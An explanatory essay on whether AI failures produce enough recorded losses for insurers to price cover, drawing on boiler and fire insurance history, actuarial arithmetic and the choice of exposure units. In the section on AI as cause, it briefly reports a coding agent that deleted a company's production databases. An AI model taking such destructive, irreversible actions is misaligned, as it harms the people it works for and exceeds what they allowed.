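# Whether AI Produces Enough Recorded Losses for Insurers to Learn From

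## How insurers turn losses into prices

Insurers record losses over time to improve their estimates of how often losses occur and how much they cost. This is called actuarial learning, and it is largely how insurers price coverage for house fires, car crashes and workplace injuries. They now have to decide whether they can price coverage for AI failures the same way, which depends on whether AI produces enough recorded losses to learn from.

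Losses from AI vary widely. A customer-service chatbot may give a wrong answer, leaving the company to reimburse a customer for a small expense. A fraudster may use a deepfake (a synthetic voice or video of a real person) to talk an employee into making a payment. A catastrophic failure of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, would cause losses larger than its developer and insurers could pay. The first two kinds of loss already happen, but nobody has yet recorded a catastrophic one.

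### The arithmetic of a premium

*Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, explains that an insurer sells a promise about the future and finds out the cost afterwards. A shoemaker, by contrast, knows what a pair of shoes cost to make before selling it. The insurer therefore has to estimate its cost, and a few terms describe how.

A loss is harm that someone can state as a sum of money, whether or not anyone claims for it. A claim is a demand for payment from an insurer or the party said to be responsible. Werner and Modlin use "loss" more narrowly to mean the amount an insurer has paid or owes under a policy. That definition suits a pricing manual, but it leaves out unreported harm and uninsured harm, and AI may cause a good deal of both.

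Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce a loss. In home insurance, one unit is one house insured for one year; in US workers' compensation, it is usually $100 of annual payroll. Frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, and severity is the size of a loss. Multiplying frequency by average severity gives the pure premium, which is the expected loss per unit of exposure.

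Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 similar machines for a year, and 20 losses follow, averaging $5,000 each. (The figures are invented.)

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000 machines for one year | 1,000 |
| Total losses | 20 × $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Frequency | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 0.02, or 2% |
| Average severity | $100,000 ÷ 20 | $5,000 |
| Pure premium | 0.02 × $5,000 | $100 |

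The $100 covers only losses. The insurer also has to handle claims, pay brokers, run an office and earn a profit. If that comes to $60 a machine, it charges $160. Its loss ratio, meaning losses divided by the premiums earned to cover them, is $100,000 ÷ $160,000, or 62.5%. Insurers watch this ratio closely, usually with the cost of handling claims added to the losses, because a rising ratio is an early sign that the price is too low.

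Some claims arrive late, so at the end of the year the insurer may know of only 15 of the 20 losses. It adds an allowance for claims that nobody has reported yet, and another for known claims that will cost more than first expected. The $100 is partly an estimate until the last claim closes, which can take years.

The other complication is that insurers normally calculate frequency from reported claims. If the owners of ten more machines suffered losses of the same size but paid for them without claiming, the insurer would still calculate a pure premium of $100, while the true cost of the hazard would be $150. The lower figure is adequate for the insurer as long as those owners keep paying for their own losses. If they all start claiming, the insurer's costs rise by half even though the machines are no more dangerous.

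### The learning cycle

An insurer can set a first price from one year's figures. It starts to learn when it repeats the cycle of insuring, recording losses, comparing the results with what it expected, setting new prices (re-rating) and attaching conditions to the cover.

Suppose that in the second year the same 1,000 machines produce 30 losses instead of 20, still averaging $5,000. The observed pure premium is now $150 and the loss ratio is almost 94%. With $60 of other costs per machine, the insurer loses $50 on each. Werner and Modlin advise actuaries to compare actual claim frequencies with expected ones routinely, so that they can spot a gap early and look for its source. The extra ten losses could be bad luck, or the machines could be wearing out.

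The insurer sets its rates to cover future losses, and uses past losses only to help predict them. It might give last year's losses half the weight (actuaries call this weight credibility) and its old estimate the other half, which yields $125. If repair costs are rising by 4% a year, the figure becomes $130 and the premium $190. The insurer would also adjust for changes in the law or in the kind of customer who buys the policy.

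Suppose the claims files also show that 12 of the 30 losses came from machines without a safety guard. The insurer can then require guards. If guards had prevented all 12 losses, the other 18 would have implied a pure premium of $90. Fire insurers took this approach further by founding the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, whose model codes still shape American building rules, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

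*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists several ways insurers can set conditions: requiring safety standards for cover, charging safer customers lower premiums, auditing or monitoring customers directly, and refusing to pay when a customer has broken the terms. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining it.) He gives the example of cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, where insurers came to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication. For AI, Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, propose periodic audits, documented governance or outside validation of the customer's systems. Audits would also give the insurer information it can't get from claims alone. But a condition that works reduces the risk, so losses from before it took effect overstate the current danger.

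Insurers cannot start turning AI losses into prices until they sell policies that cover those losses. The Insurance Services Office, which publishes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced an exclusion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or audio), with an effective date of January 2026 for general liability policies, according to CSIS. An insurer that adopts the exclusion should pay few AI claims under those policies and will learn little from them. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) instead urge insurers to sell small trial products now to gain experience before the data are good.

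### What the cycle needs from losses

Comparison works only if losses occur often enough. The machines had a pure premium of $100 because 20 of them failed each year at $5,000 apiece. A single $5 million disaster with a one-in-fifty chance of happening each year, spread over the same 1,000 machines, also gives a pure premium of $100. After ten years, an insurer covering the machine failures has about 200 losses to study, while an insurer covering the disaster has an 82% chance of having seen none. Its records would then imply a pure premium of zero. If the disaster has happened once, they would imply $500 a machine, five times the correct figure.

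Someone also has to notice the loss and connect it with its cause. A customer who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never learn that the advice was bad. Deepfake fraud is easier to notice because money has gone missing, but the insurer may file it under crime or cyber without recording that AI was involved. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent-AI exposure" for losses that fall on policies written without AI in mind. The insurer learns nothing about AI from paying such a claim unless a claims handler records the part AI played.

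Insurers also have little data on exposure. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market, and CSIS quotes its finding that the answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases", partly because underwriters collected little information about customers' use of AI. An insurer that does not know how many of its customers run chatbots cannot turn a count of chatbot losses into a frequency. This could change fairly quickly, because insurers can ask customers for the information. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, now ask applicants structured questions about AI governance.

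Insurers next have to put a monetary value on the loss. The amount of a fraudulent transfer is known, but there is no ready figure for the goodwill a company loses over a wrong answer, and a lawsuit may take years to produce one. Insurers can sometimes draw on older experience. Trout points out that they already know roughly what an intellectual property lawsuit costs, whether a person or an AI did the copying.

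Finally, the conditions that produced the losses have to persist. When insurers adjust a large customer's premium to its own claims history, they usually look back over two to five years. Werner and Modlin explain that a short period responds faster to change, while a long one is less affected by a few unusual claims. Changes that call for correction, they write, include inflation, new laws and a different mix of customers. Actuaries have long practice with all of these, but correction is harder when the insured technology itself is replaced within the period. Trout, who is optimistic about AI insurance in general, concedes that models which assume past losses predict future ones may not work.

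### Berliner's criteria and generative AI

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether private insurance can cover a risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set it out in 1982 in *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. The version used by CSIS and the Geneva Association has nine criteria. Five are actuarial. Two concern the market and require premiums to be both adequate and affordable, and limits on cover to be acceptable to buyers. The last two require the insurance to be consistent with public policy and permitted by law. Other versions differ. Leung and colleagues, for example, count eight criteria and condense them to six. One of the six is that losses are independent of one another, which fails when one fault in a widely used model causes losses for many policyholders together (insurers call this accumulation).

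Jia and colleagues applied the nine criteria to generative AI in October 2025. Their findings on the actuarial five were as follows.

| Criterion | What an insurable risk requires | Jia and colleagues on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, with some predictability | Hard to judge where nobody validates systems systematically |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could bear the worst case | Faulty code or fraud in critical sectors could cause very large losses |
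| Average loss amount | The typical loss is moderate | Potentially high, with little history to estimate it from |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to assess | Hard to estimate now; sufficient "in the mid-term" |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify systems and how firms manage them |

Loss frequency and information asymmetry most directly affect whether insurers can learn from a record, because they concern how often losses happen and how much of the risk an insurer can observe. Insurers also need a run of past cases to judge randomness and average loss. But thousands of small chatbot claims are very little help in estimating the maximum possible loss from a model.

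Jia and colleagues consider maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry the most serious obstacles. Their worst rating means that a risk violates a criterion under traditional insurance models, and they give it only to actuarial criteria. Since then, insurers have had trouble examining the AI models themselves, as well as customers' systems. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that insurers will struggle to price the most advanced models if independent experts cannot examine them. The warning concerned Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners.

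Jia and colleagues are more hopeful about loss frequency, but they offer little evidence. They expect the pool of insurable risks to grow as firms use the technology more widely, and they cite a McKinsey survey in which 71% of respondents had adopted generative AI in at least one business function by 2025, up from 33% in 2023. They also surveyed 600 people in six countries who make or influence insurance decisions at firms already using generative AI, and 34.7% reported inaccurate or misleading output. This suggests that failures are common, but the figure doesn't include amounts lost, so it doesn't show how many failures caused losses of any size. Jia and colleagues call the ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

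A single rating for generative AI also hides the possibility that insurers will soon learn to price some AI losses but have no claims to learn from on others for a long time. The forecast that losses will be frequent enough for insurers to learn from is believable for chatbot errors and payment fraud, which grow with use. The worry about maximum possible loss comes mostly from much larger failures, and wider use of chatbots produces no claims history for those.

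### The answers in dispute

The question is whether AI losses are frequent, visible and well recorded enough for the learning cycle to work, and for which kinds of loss. One view is that the loss record will grow as AI use spreads, much as it did for earlier technologies. Another is that the record will stay too sparse, incomplete and outdated to support prices, because many losses go unreported and developers replace their systems faster than claims come in. A third view, which Trout defends, is that insurers can price AI risk without a long record by testing live systems and modelling how they might fail.

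## What boiler and fire insurers had to learn from

By the middle of the twentieth century, boiler and fire insurers were setting rates with the help of pooled loss statistics. People who expect insurers to learn to price AI risk by counting losses can cite both as precedents. But boiler insurers were in business for decades before loss statistics governed their rates, and American fire insurers for well over a century. Until then, they relied on judgement and on inspecting what they insured.

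### Inspection came before insurance

A steam boiler is a closed vessel that heats water under pressure. If the shell tears, the pressure drops and the hot water turns rapidly to steam, with enough force to throw the boiler through a building. In the 1850s, about 90 American boilers exploded each year, according to the company history of HSB, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Most people considered the explosions acts of God. Factory owners assumed that their boilers would explode and that they would lose a worker or two.

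The first organised response to boiler explosions came in England after a disastrous explosion in 1854, according to Frank Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (1916), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society. The following year, steam users in Manchester formed an association to inspect boilers and prevent explosions, but it did not cover losses. Fitch thinks this omission may have led to the founding in 1859 of the first company to offer insurance along with inspections.

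A club of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, also had the idea of combining insurance with inspection, and some of them founded HSB in 1866. For them, paying for losses was secondary to inspection. They reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection, since the company would have to pay if its inspectors missed something.

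The founders had very little to base a price on. Fitch writes that they studied the "meager experience" of the English companies but probably relied mostly on their own judgement of inspection costs and likely losses. They set a yearly premium of 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured, with a minimum of $30. In his example, a plant had $750 of cover on each of two boilers and $2,500 on machinery and buildings, or $4,000 in all. The owner paid 1%, or $40 a year, at a pressure of 80 pounds, and the rate rose with pressure up to 1.5%, or $60.

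Fitch reports that in his own day inspection took about half of all premiums. If it had also taken half of the $40 premium, and the other $20 had been free to pay losses, the company would have broken even with one total loss a year for every 200 such plants. But Fitch mentions no count of boilers and explosions that the founders could have used to check that rate.

Insurers kept the percentage method until they introduced a manual of rates in 1913. By then the method suited the business poorly, because a single "blanket" policy now covered the owner's property, other people's property, and liability for deaths and injuries. The average rate had also fallen below 1%. Some of that fall may reflect what insurers had learned, but competition could also explain it. Hartford had no competitors in the American market for 17 years, but by 1916 it was one of 13 companies selling boiler cover.

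### What the explosion records contained

Engineers were collecting records of boiler explosions before Hartford opened. Edward Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) reprints a paper he read to British mechanical engineers in August 1866. He had compiled 1,046 explosions since the start of the century, which had killed 4,076 people. He could not assign a cause to 397 of them and did not know the type of boiler in 232.

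Marten complained that newspapers described the damage at length but usually left out the boiler's construction, dimensions and working pressure. The inspection associations published better reports, but they withheld place names, so nobody else could match a report to an explosion. Most explosions of the balloon boiler, a large, round, weak design common at collieries, never reached his list. These boilers stood in isolated places and their explosions seldom did enough damage to attract attention, although Marten thought perhaps no other type had exploded more often.

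The list was still useful for understanding causes. Marten found ordinary explanations for the explosions, at a time when some people believed that steam could decompose into an explosive gas. A jury had reached a verdict to that effect that same year. Among the 649 explosions with a known cause, 145 involved worn or corroded boilers, 137 excessive pressure and 125 faulty construction or neglected repairs. He concluded that a boiler was far more likely to have weakened gradually, until it could not bear even its normal pressure, than to have met a sudden surge. This was useful to insurers because an inspector can often find a weakening boiler before it bursts.

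American records had a different gap, the number of boilers in use. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in March 1881, used Hartford's records to report 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. The engineering book *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887 and adds that many others no doubt went unrecorded. These totals are about twice the annual figure for the 1850s, but without a count of boilers they can't show whether the average boiler had become more or less dangerous.

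### Defects as a second source of learning

Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers in November 1889 and reported 8,746 defects, according to the company's monthly magazine, *The Locomotive*. They considered 681 defects dangerous and judged 36 boilers unsafe for further use. The magazine also listed every explosion the company had heard of anywhere in the country, and there were 17 that month. Only five entries gave a figure for the damage, ranging from several hundred dollars at a tannery to $15,000 at a steelworks.

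There were 40 dangerous defects on one list for each explosion on the other. The two lists cover different sets of boilers, so this ratio does not give the odds that a dangerous defect would lead to an explosion. The defect count also had a measure of exposure, the number of boilers visited. Inspectors had found about seven dangerous defects for every 100 boilers, and the company could follow that rate from month to month without waiting for explosions.

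Fitch reports that inspectors found 1,685,920 defects from 1906 to 1915, of which 184,240, or about 11%, were dangerous. The proportion varied widely by kind of defect. In 1915, inspectors found 42,673 cases of scale stuck to the boiler and considered fewer than 4% of them dangerous. They also found 15,156 cases of defective tubes or flues and considered 44% of those dangerous. They found 40 boilers with no pressure gauge and classed all of them as dangerous. An insurer could use these figures to decide what its inspectors should look for and what repairs to demand. It could hardly have made those decisions from a list of 17 explosions a month.

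Setting a premium from defects is harder, because the insurer would need to know how many dangerous defects would have caused an explosion if left uncorrected, and owners normally corrected them. Estimating disasters from near misses involves the same difficulty. Fitch claims only that the inspections had "probably" prevented some very disastrous explosions. He also writes that experience had shown inspection to lower the loss ratio, but he gives no figures.

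By 1942 boiler insurers had proper loss statistics. *Boiler and Machinery Insurance* (Seymour Smith, 1942) describes companies reporting to a common bureau how long they had insured each type of boiler, what losses followed and what the inspections cost. The bureau used these reports to calculate loss frequencies per object-year (one boiler insured for one year), and the 1942 rate revision used five years of this data. Between 1937 and 1941, losses took only 12.3% of boiler premiums, while inspection took 41.3%. Because insurers spent most of the premium left after losses on prevention and running the business, the low loss ratio was not the sign of a far too high price that it would normally be.

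Before calculating the 1942 rates, the insurers increased the recorded losses by 50% because many factories had begun running their power plants around the clock and spare parts were becoming scarce. Smith says they chose that figure purely on judgement. If they had waited for the extra losses to appear in the records, the emergency might have ended before the higher rates took effect.

### How fire insurers rated a building

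Fire insurers had plenty of losses to learn from. Brearley (1916), in *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force*, put the American average at 1,500 fires a day, about as many as there were boiler explosions in eight years. If plentiful losses were enough to get insurers using statistics, fire insurers should have been using them long before boiler insurers were.

For much of the nineteenth century, fire insurers left rates largely to local agents, who relied on their personal knowledge of the area, according to a history by Dalit Baranoff. In the 1880s, agents in many cities formed boards that fixed prices jointly. The boards inspected property, drew up detailed rating charts and shared what their members knew. Baranoff calls the result "a crude approximation of an actuarial science".

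Some of these boards used schedule rating, which starts from the rate for a standard building and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature that changes the risk. *Fire Insurance Ratemaking*, a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, treats F. C. Moore's Universal Mercantile Schedule of 1893 as a landmark in schedule rating. The New York State Legislature's *Report of the Joint Committee of the Senate and Assembly* (1911) explains the method with the following invented example.

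| Feature of the building | Cents per $100 of insurance |
|---|---|
| Standard five-storey brick building, 5,000 square feet per floor | 50 |
| Three extra storeys | +32 |
| 2,000 square feet of extra floor area | +6 |
| Open elevator shafts | +6 |
| Fire extinguishers | −5 |
| Final rate | 89 |

The owner of this building could see that enclosing the elevator shafts would save 6 cents on every $100 of cover. Automatic sprinklers were expensive to install, but lower premiums generally covered the cost in two to five years. The committee believed that schedule rating was doing more than anything else to improve construction and reduce fire losses.

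The committee was less impressed by the source of the numbers. It accepted that loss experience could settle only the main charges in a schedule, and that underwriters would have to use judgement for most of the detail. A schedule could therefore rank one woodworking shop correctly against another and still charge woodworkers too much compared with metalworkers. Bargaining also distorted rates. Owners of well-protected houses generally paid too much and owners of hazardous property too little because, the committee said, small premiums are easier to collect than large ones.

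### Why the loss records stayed private

An insurer could test a rating schedule by comparing it with losses for each class of property. The New York State Legislature's committee found that even the largest company had too few cases to do this for every class. The rating organisations, which set prices for everyone, had no classified loss records. Their members compared impressions of their own business instead.

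The companies kept their figures to themselves because a company that knew which classes were overpriced could pursue those customers and leave the underpriced ones to its rivals. Underwriters had often tried to persuade companies to combine their records for rate-making, but had failed every time. About 20 companies in Chicago had pooled theirs, but they used the results to decide which business to accept. The committee concluded that the state would probably have to collect the data itself.

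Claims records also understated fire damage. The committee cited statistics for one class of building in which 82 of every 100 fires destroyed less than a tenth of the property's value. If each property was worth $100, the 100 fires destroyed $916 of property in total. But if every owner had bought only $10 of insurance, the companies would have paid $344, and their payment records would have included every fire but less than half the damage.

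New York passed a law in 1911 requiring uniform statistics on premiums and losses. The next year its insurance superintendent asked companies for their classified records back to 1900, according to J. H. Finnegan's *Statistics of the National Board of Fire Underwriters* (1956). The National Board, the fire insurers' trade body, responded by creating an Actuarial Bureau to collect the figures. Finnegan dates the bureau to 1915, while Baranoff dates it to 1914.

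The bureau began with 584 classes of occupancy but soon found that figures for such narrow classes were of little value. It cut the number to 154 in 1918 and, after further changes, to 26 in 1932. Many of those turned out to be too broad, so it raised the number to 115 in 1947. The sum of the individual loss reports for a state also seldom agreed with the companies' annual accounts, so from 1939 the bureau required summary figures and a written reconciliation.

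According to Finnegan, the original plan also called for companies to report their exposure, meaning the amount insured in each class, but they changed their policies so often that they could not keep the figures accurate. States gradually stopped asking for the figures, the last in 1942. After that, the bureau could compare losses with premiums to judge whether an existing rate was too high or too low, but it could not work out a rate from scratch, which requires dividing losses by the amount insured.

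The shift to statistics is hard to date to a single year. Baranoff credits the uniform data collected from the 1910s with making modern actuarial science possible in fire insurance. Yet *The Uniform Statistical Plan*, a paper that uses the 115 classes of 1947, treats the proper use of the data as a problem facing rating bureaus. Another actuarial paper, *Revision of Rates Applicable to a Class of Property Fire Insurance*, describes bureaus using the National Board's statistics to revise rates, though each building with its own specific rate still needed an inspection. So by about the middle of the century, statistics helped set the general level of fire rates, but inspectors still decided much of the difference between buildings.

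### Disasters that insurers could not average

Pooling worked for ordinary fires. The New York State Legislature's committee thought that these gave "a remarkably stable average" and that a large fire insurer was nearly as stable as a life insurer unless a city burned down. Pooling worked less well for conflagrations, the fires that spread across whole districts. Baranoff gives the results of five conflagrations.

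| Conflagration | Effect on insurers | Share of insured losses paid |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 1835 | 23 of 26 local companies went bankrupt | Not given |
| Chicago, 1871 | 68 of about 200 companies went bankrupt | About 40% |
| Boston, 1872 | Another 32 went bankrupt | About 70% |
| Baltimore, 1904 | A few Maryland companies went bankrupt | 90% |
| San Francisco, 1906 | 20 suspended business, some temporarily | About 90% |

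Insurers became better at surviving these fires. After 1835 they spread their business over many cities, and from the 1880s the local boards kept prices high enough for insurers to build reserves for the next disaster. Neither step required knowing when it would come or how large it would be.

The New York State Legislature's committee tried to put a price on the risk of great fires. Four such fires in the previous 40 years had cost insurers about $400 million. The committee treated this as 50 years' worth of losses and charged it to the 20 largest cities, where it came to 30% or 40% of all premiums. It concluded that the result had very little practical use, because a single fire in New York could make the calculation "ridiculous" and bankrupt most of the world's insurers.

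The committee's result depended heavily on one fire. By Baranoff's figures, the San Francisco fire cost insurers about $225 million, more than the other three fires together. If the committee had done the same calculation in 1905, before that fire, its figure for the annual cost would have been less than half as large.

The committee proposed eliminating conflagrations. Engineers had already begun inspecting cities and grading their fire protection, and insurers had used the grades in underwriting since 1909, according to ISO's *Origins of Public Protection Grading*. Better construction and firefighting eventually ended the great city fires, before insurers had recorded enough of them to calculate a reliable average.

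Fitch reached a similar view about boilers. An explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. At Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, 36 boilers exploded at the same time. He thought estimating the timing or cost of the next such disaster from past ones was as hopeless as doing the same for earthquakes. He wrote that the wisest course was to provide the best possible inspection.

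He still had to charge something for it. The pricing formula that he considered perhaps the best available was:

Premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10MN

N is the number of boilers, M is the insurance in thousands of dollars, and L adjusts for the district, because inspectors had to travel further in some districts than in others. The first two terms pay for inspection and other expenses, and the last two pay for losses. Two boilers with $300,000 of cover would cost $50 + $600 + $60, or $710 before the district adjustment.

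Fitch meant the last term to allow for the extra hazard of having more boilers and, in part, for catastrophes. In this example it is only $60, so an insurer would need that charge from more than 4,000 such policies to pay for one loss the size of Brockton's. Fitch called the charge equitable but gave no calculation to support it. So insurers were willing to cover a catastrophe they could not estimate, for a limited sum and at a price based on judgement.

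### What to look for in AI losses

Insurers need a unit they can count before they can base prices on AI losses. Boiler insurers had an obvious unit, the boiler, but counting boilers could mislead them. Fitch describes owners replacing three boilers with a single large one. An insurer that assumed $6,000 of cover per boiler would have collected a third of the old premium for a hazard that had probably increased. The choice of unit is less obvious for AI, since an insurer could count chatbots, conversations or companies that use chatbots.

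The losses also have to be visible. Explosions are hard to miss, yet the ones at remote collieries were still missing from Marten's list. A chatbot's wrong answer is much easier to overlook. Boiler inspectors could also look for corrosion and worn tubes, which engineers had linked to explosions. Insurers would have a second way to learn about AI if they could find defects as clearly linked to losses.

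Old losses stay relevant only while designs stay similar. Smith notes that boiler insurers went from 1930 to 1942 without completely revising their rate manual, because economic changes affected boiler losses less than losses in other lines. Fire insurers had a harder time with new technology. The New York State Legislature's committee warned that ten-year-old experience with electric power stations would be misleading, because engineers had since corrected the early defects. AI developers replace their models in much less than ten years, so insurers should look for losses that recur from one model to the next.

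Finally, insurers have to share their records. Fire insurers had 1,500 fires a day to learn from, yet their rating bodies had no common loss data until New York demanded it. Each company's files were too small to cover every class of property. AI insurers are starting with far fewer claims, so they have even more reason to pool them, but they also have the same commercial reasons to refuse.

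## Choosing which AI losses to count, and against what

To calculate the frequency of AI losses, an insurer has to decide which losses to count and what to divide them by. A poor choice of either can make a falling risk look like a rising one.

### Three losses and the policies that would record them

A chatbot's wrong answer, a deepfake payment fraud and a catastrophic failure of a frontier model would affect different people and lead to claims under different insurance policies.

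| Loss | Who loses | Who might pay | Where an insurer would record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's wrong answer | The customer who relied on it | The company running the chatbot, or its insurer if the sum is large enough | Professional or technology liability, or a specialist AI policy |
| Deepfake payment fraud | The company whose employee sent the money | The company's crime or cyber insurer, up to a limit | Crime insurance, or the fraud section of a cyber policy |
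| Catastrophic frontier-model failure | Possibly many people and firms with no link to the developer | The developer and its insurers until their money runs out, then victims or governments | The developer's liability policies and the victims' own policies |

Companies probably settle most complaints about wrong chatbot answers themselves, because the sums fall below the deductible (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays). The insurer's files would then contain only the larger cases. To count the smaller ones, the insurer would need the companies' refund records, which may not show that a chatbot was involved.

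One deepfake fraud can lead to claims under two policies. Leung and colleagues note that an add-on to a cyber policy may cover the cost of responding to a fake video, while cover for the stolen money depends on the wording of the crime policy. Anyone combining the two insurers' records could count the fraud twice. If the crime insurer refuses to pay, the record of paid claims may include only the response costs.

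Insurers' payments would also understate the harm from a catastrophic failure. If a failure caused $50 billion of harm and the developer had $1 billion of liability cover (hypothetical figures), its liability insurers would record a $1 billion loss. The rest would be spread across the victims' own policies or go uninsured. Analysts would need to count the total harm as the loss and estimate it from sources other than claims files.

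### AI as cause and AI as instrument

When a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund terms, the AI's own output causes the loss, whereas in a deepfake fraud a criminal uses AI to cause it. Criminals tricked employees into sending money long before deepfakes, so crime insurers already have a category for these claims.

Insurers usually classify a claim by the event the policy covers, such as fraud, a data breach or a professional error. Some cyber insurers have now confirmed that covered events include those involving AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), their wording treats a security failure caused by AI like any other security failure, and deepfake instructions as grounds for a funds-transfer fraud claim. This makes payment more certain but gives insurers little reason to classify the claim under AI.

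That may be good enough for pricing crime insurance. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, lists more frequent and more severe claims of existing kinds among the effects of AI. An insurer can see such an increase in its total fraud claims, but counting only deepfake frauds could exaggerate it. Suppose criminals commit 100 payment frauds by email one year, then 60 by email and 50 by deepfake the next. The total rises by only ten, although the insurer would count 50 new AI losses.

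Losses that AI causes directly are easier to miss altogether. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of PocketOS, a software company whose coding agent (an AI system that can take actions as well as write text) deleted its production databases in April 2026. Insurers generally write cyber policies on the assumption that an unauthorised person got in. The agent had valid credentials, so there was no intruder and possibly no insured event. An insurer could therefore have a good record of deepfake fraud, filed under another name, but no record of agents damaging their owners' systems.

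A claims handler could avoid much of this confusion by recording the type of loss and the role of AI separately. A deepfake fraud would then be recorded as "payment fraud, AI as instrument". The crime insurer could count it in its fraud total, and a researcher studying AI could still find it.

### Silent cover

The "silent-AI exposure" that Leung and colleagues describe is one form of silent cover. According to Insurance Times (2026), silent cover arises when a policy is unclear about whether it covers a risk, so the insurer may have to pay claims it did not expect or price for. Tom Hughes of the International Underwriting Association, a trade body, told the magazine that common definitions of a "computer system" in cyber policies certainly include generative AI.

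Fenwick, a law firm, gives the example of a cyber policy that pays for a data breach involving an AI system. The claims handler would probably record the claim as "data breach", especially if the form had no field for AI. If such claims became common, the insurer would notice that breaches were costing more and raise its prices. But it would not know that AI was the reason, so it could not charge less to companies that used AI safely.

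The exposure can be just as hard to see. Kynd, a cyber risk company, said in a July 2026 report quoted by Insurance Times that silent AI exposure is growing "one undeclared tool at a time". Businesses are adding AI to customer service, hiring and other work faster than insurers can ask about it, and often faster than the businesses themselves keep track of it.

Surveys can show that AI losses exist. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) cites research by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-linked losses. This can't be turned into a loss frequency because it is a share of professionals, and one may have had a single client in mind while another had 20.

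Adding an AI code to claims forms would label future claims but not old ones. Lloyd's, for example, is introducing new risk codes for its 2027 year of account and leaving the reporting of earlier years unchanged. To identify older AI losses, an insurer would have to reread its claims files, which would work only where somebody had mentioned the AI.

### What to divide the losses by

An insurer can't measure the true exposure to loss, because it changes all the time. *Exposure Bases Revisited* (Bouska, 1989) gives the example of a car, which is in almost no danger of a collision in a locked garage and in much more danger on a crowded street with a drunk driver. Insurers still charge by the car-month, because it reflects the average situation and is easy to count.

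A good unit should rise and fall with expected losses and be easy to obtain and hard for the customer to manipulate. Bouska adds that underwriters shouldn't be able to manipulate it either, since some understate a customer's exposure to offer a lower price. The main candidates for AI have mixed results on these tests.

| Unit | What it captures | Who holds the figure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
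| Company-years | How many businesses use AI, and for how long | Insurers, if they ask their customers | A corner shop's chatbot counts as much as a bank's |
| Revenue | The size of the business | The company, in its accounts | It rises with prices and with sales that involve no AI |
| Conversations | How much people use a chatbot | The company or its chatbot supplier | A question about opening hours counts as much as one about medicine |
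| Agent tasks completed | How much work agents do | The company or the agent's provider | An agent may do damage during a task it never completes |
| Value of transactions | The money at risk in payments | The company and its bank | One large routine transfer can outweigh thousands of riskier ones |
| Developer-years | How many firms build frontier models, and for how long | Anyone who keeps a list of them | It ignores how capable the models are and how widely people use them |

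The choice of unit can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose companies record 50 chatbot losses in one year and 100 in the next, while conversations triple from 10 million to 30 million. Losses per million conversations fall from 5 to about 3.3, a drop of one third. But if the number of companies running chatbots grows from 1,000 to 1,500 over the same period, losses per 100 companies rise from 5 to about 6.7, an increase of one third.

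Both figures are correct. Each conversation has become safer, but the average company now holds twice as many of them. If the average loss stays the same, an insurer that charges per conversation can lower its rate, while one that charges per company has to raise it. Either way, the total cost of the losses has doubled.

Insurers also need to allow for companies that start using AI partway through a year. McClenahan (2001), in *Ratemaking*, counts three cars insured for six months as 1.5 car-years. Likewise, a company that launches a chatbot at the start of October adds a quarter of a company-year. If the number of companies using AI grew steadily from 1,000 to 3,000 during a year, their exposure would be about 2,000 company-years, and 100 losses would mean a frequency of 5%. Dividing by the 3,000 companies using AI in December would understate the frequency at 3.3%. This error is serious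 when use is growing this fast, though it is small in a mature market.

Revenue is easy to obtain, and insurers already use it for much general liability cover. But Bouska points out that a shop selling expensive imported shoes may have as much revenue as a mass-market shop while serving far fewer customers. Two retailers with equal revenue could likewise have very different numbers of chatbot conversations. She also describes closed manufacturers that no longer have sales but whose old products still injure people. Similarly, a developer that lets people download a model could stop earning money from it while the downloaded copies still cause losses.

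For chatbot errors, conversations are probably the best of these units, with company-years as a fallback. Deepfake fraud needs a unit that doesn't depend on the victim's own use of AI, because a company can fall for a fake video without using AI. American crime insurers already charge by insured value, according to Bouska, and the value of payments would also be reasonable. For catastrophic failures, developer-years are easy to count, but they are few and differ greatly.

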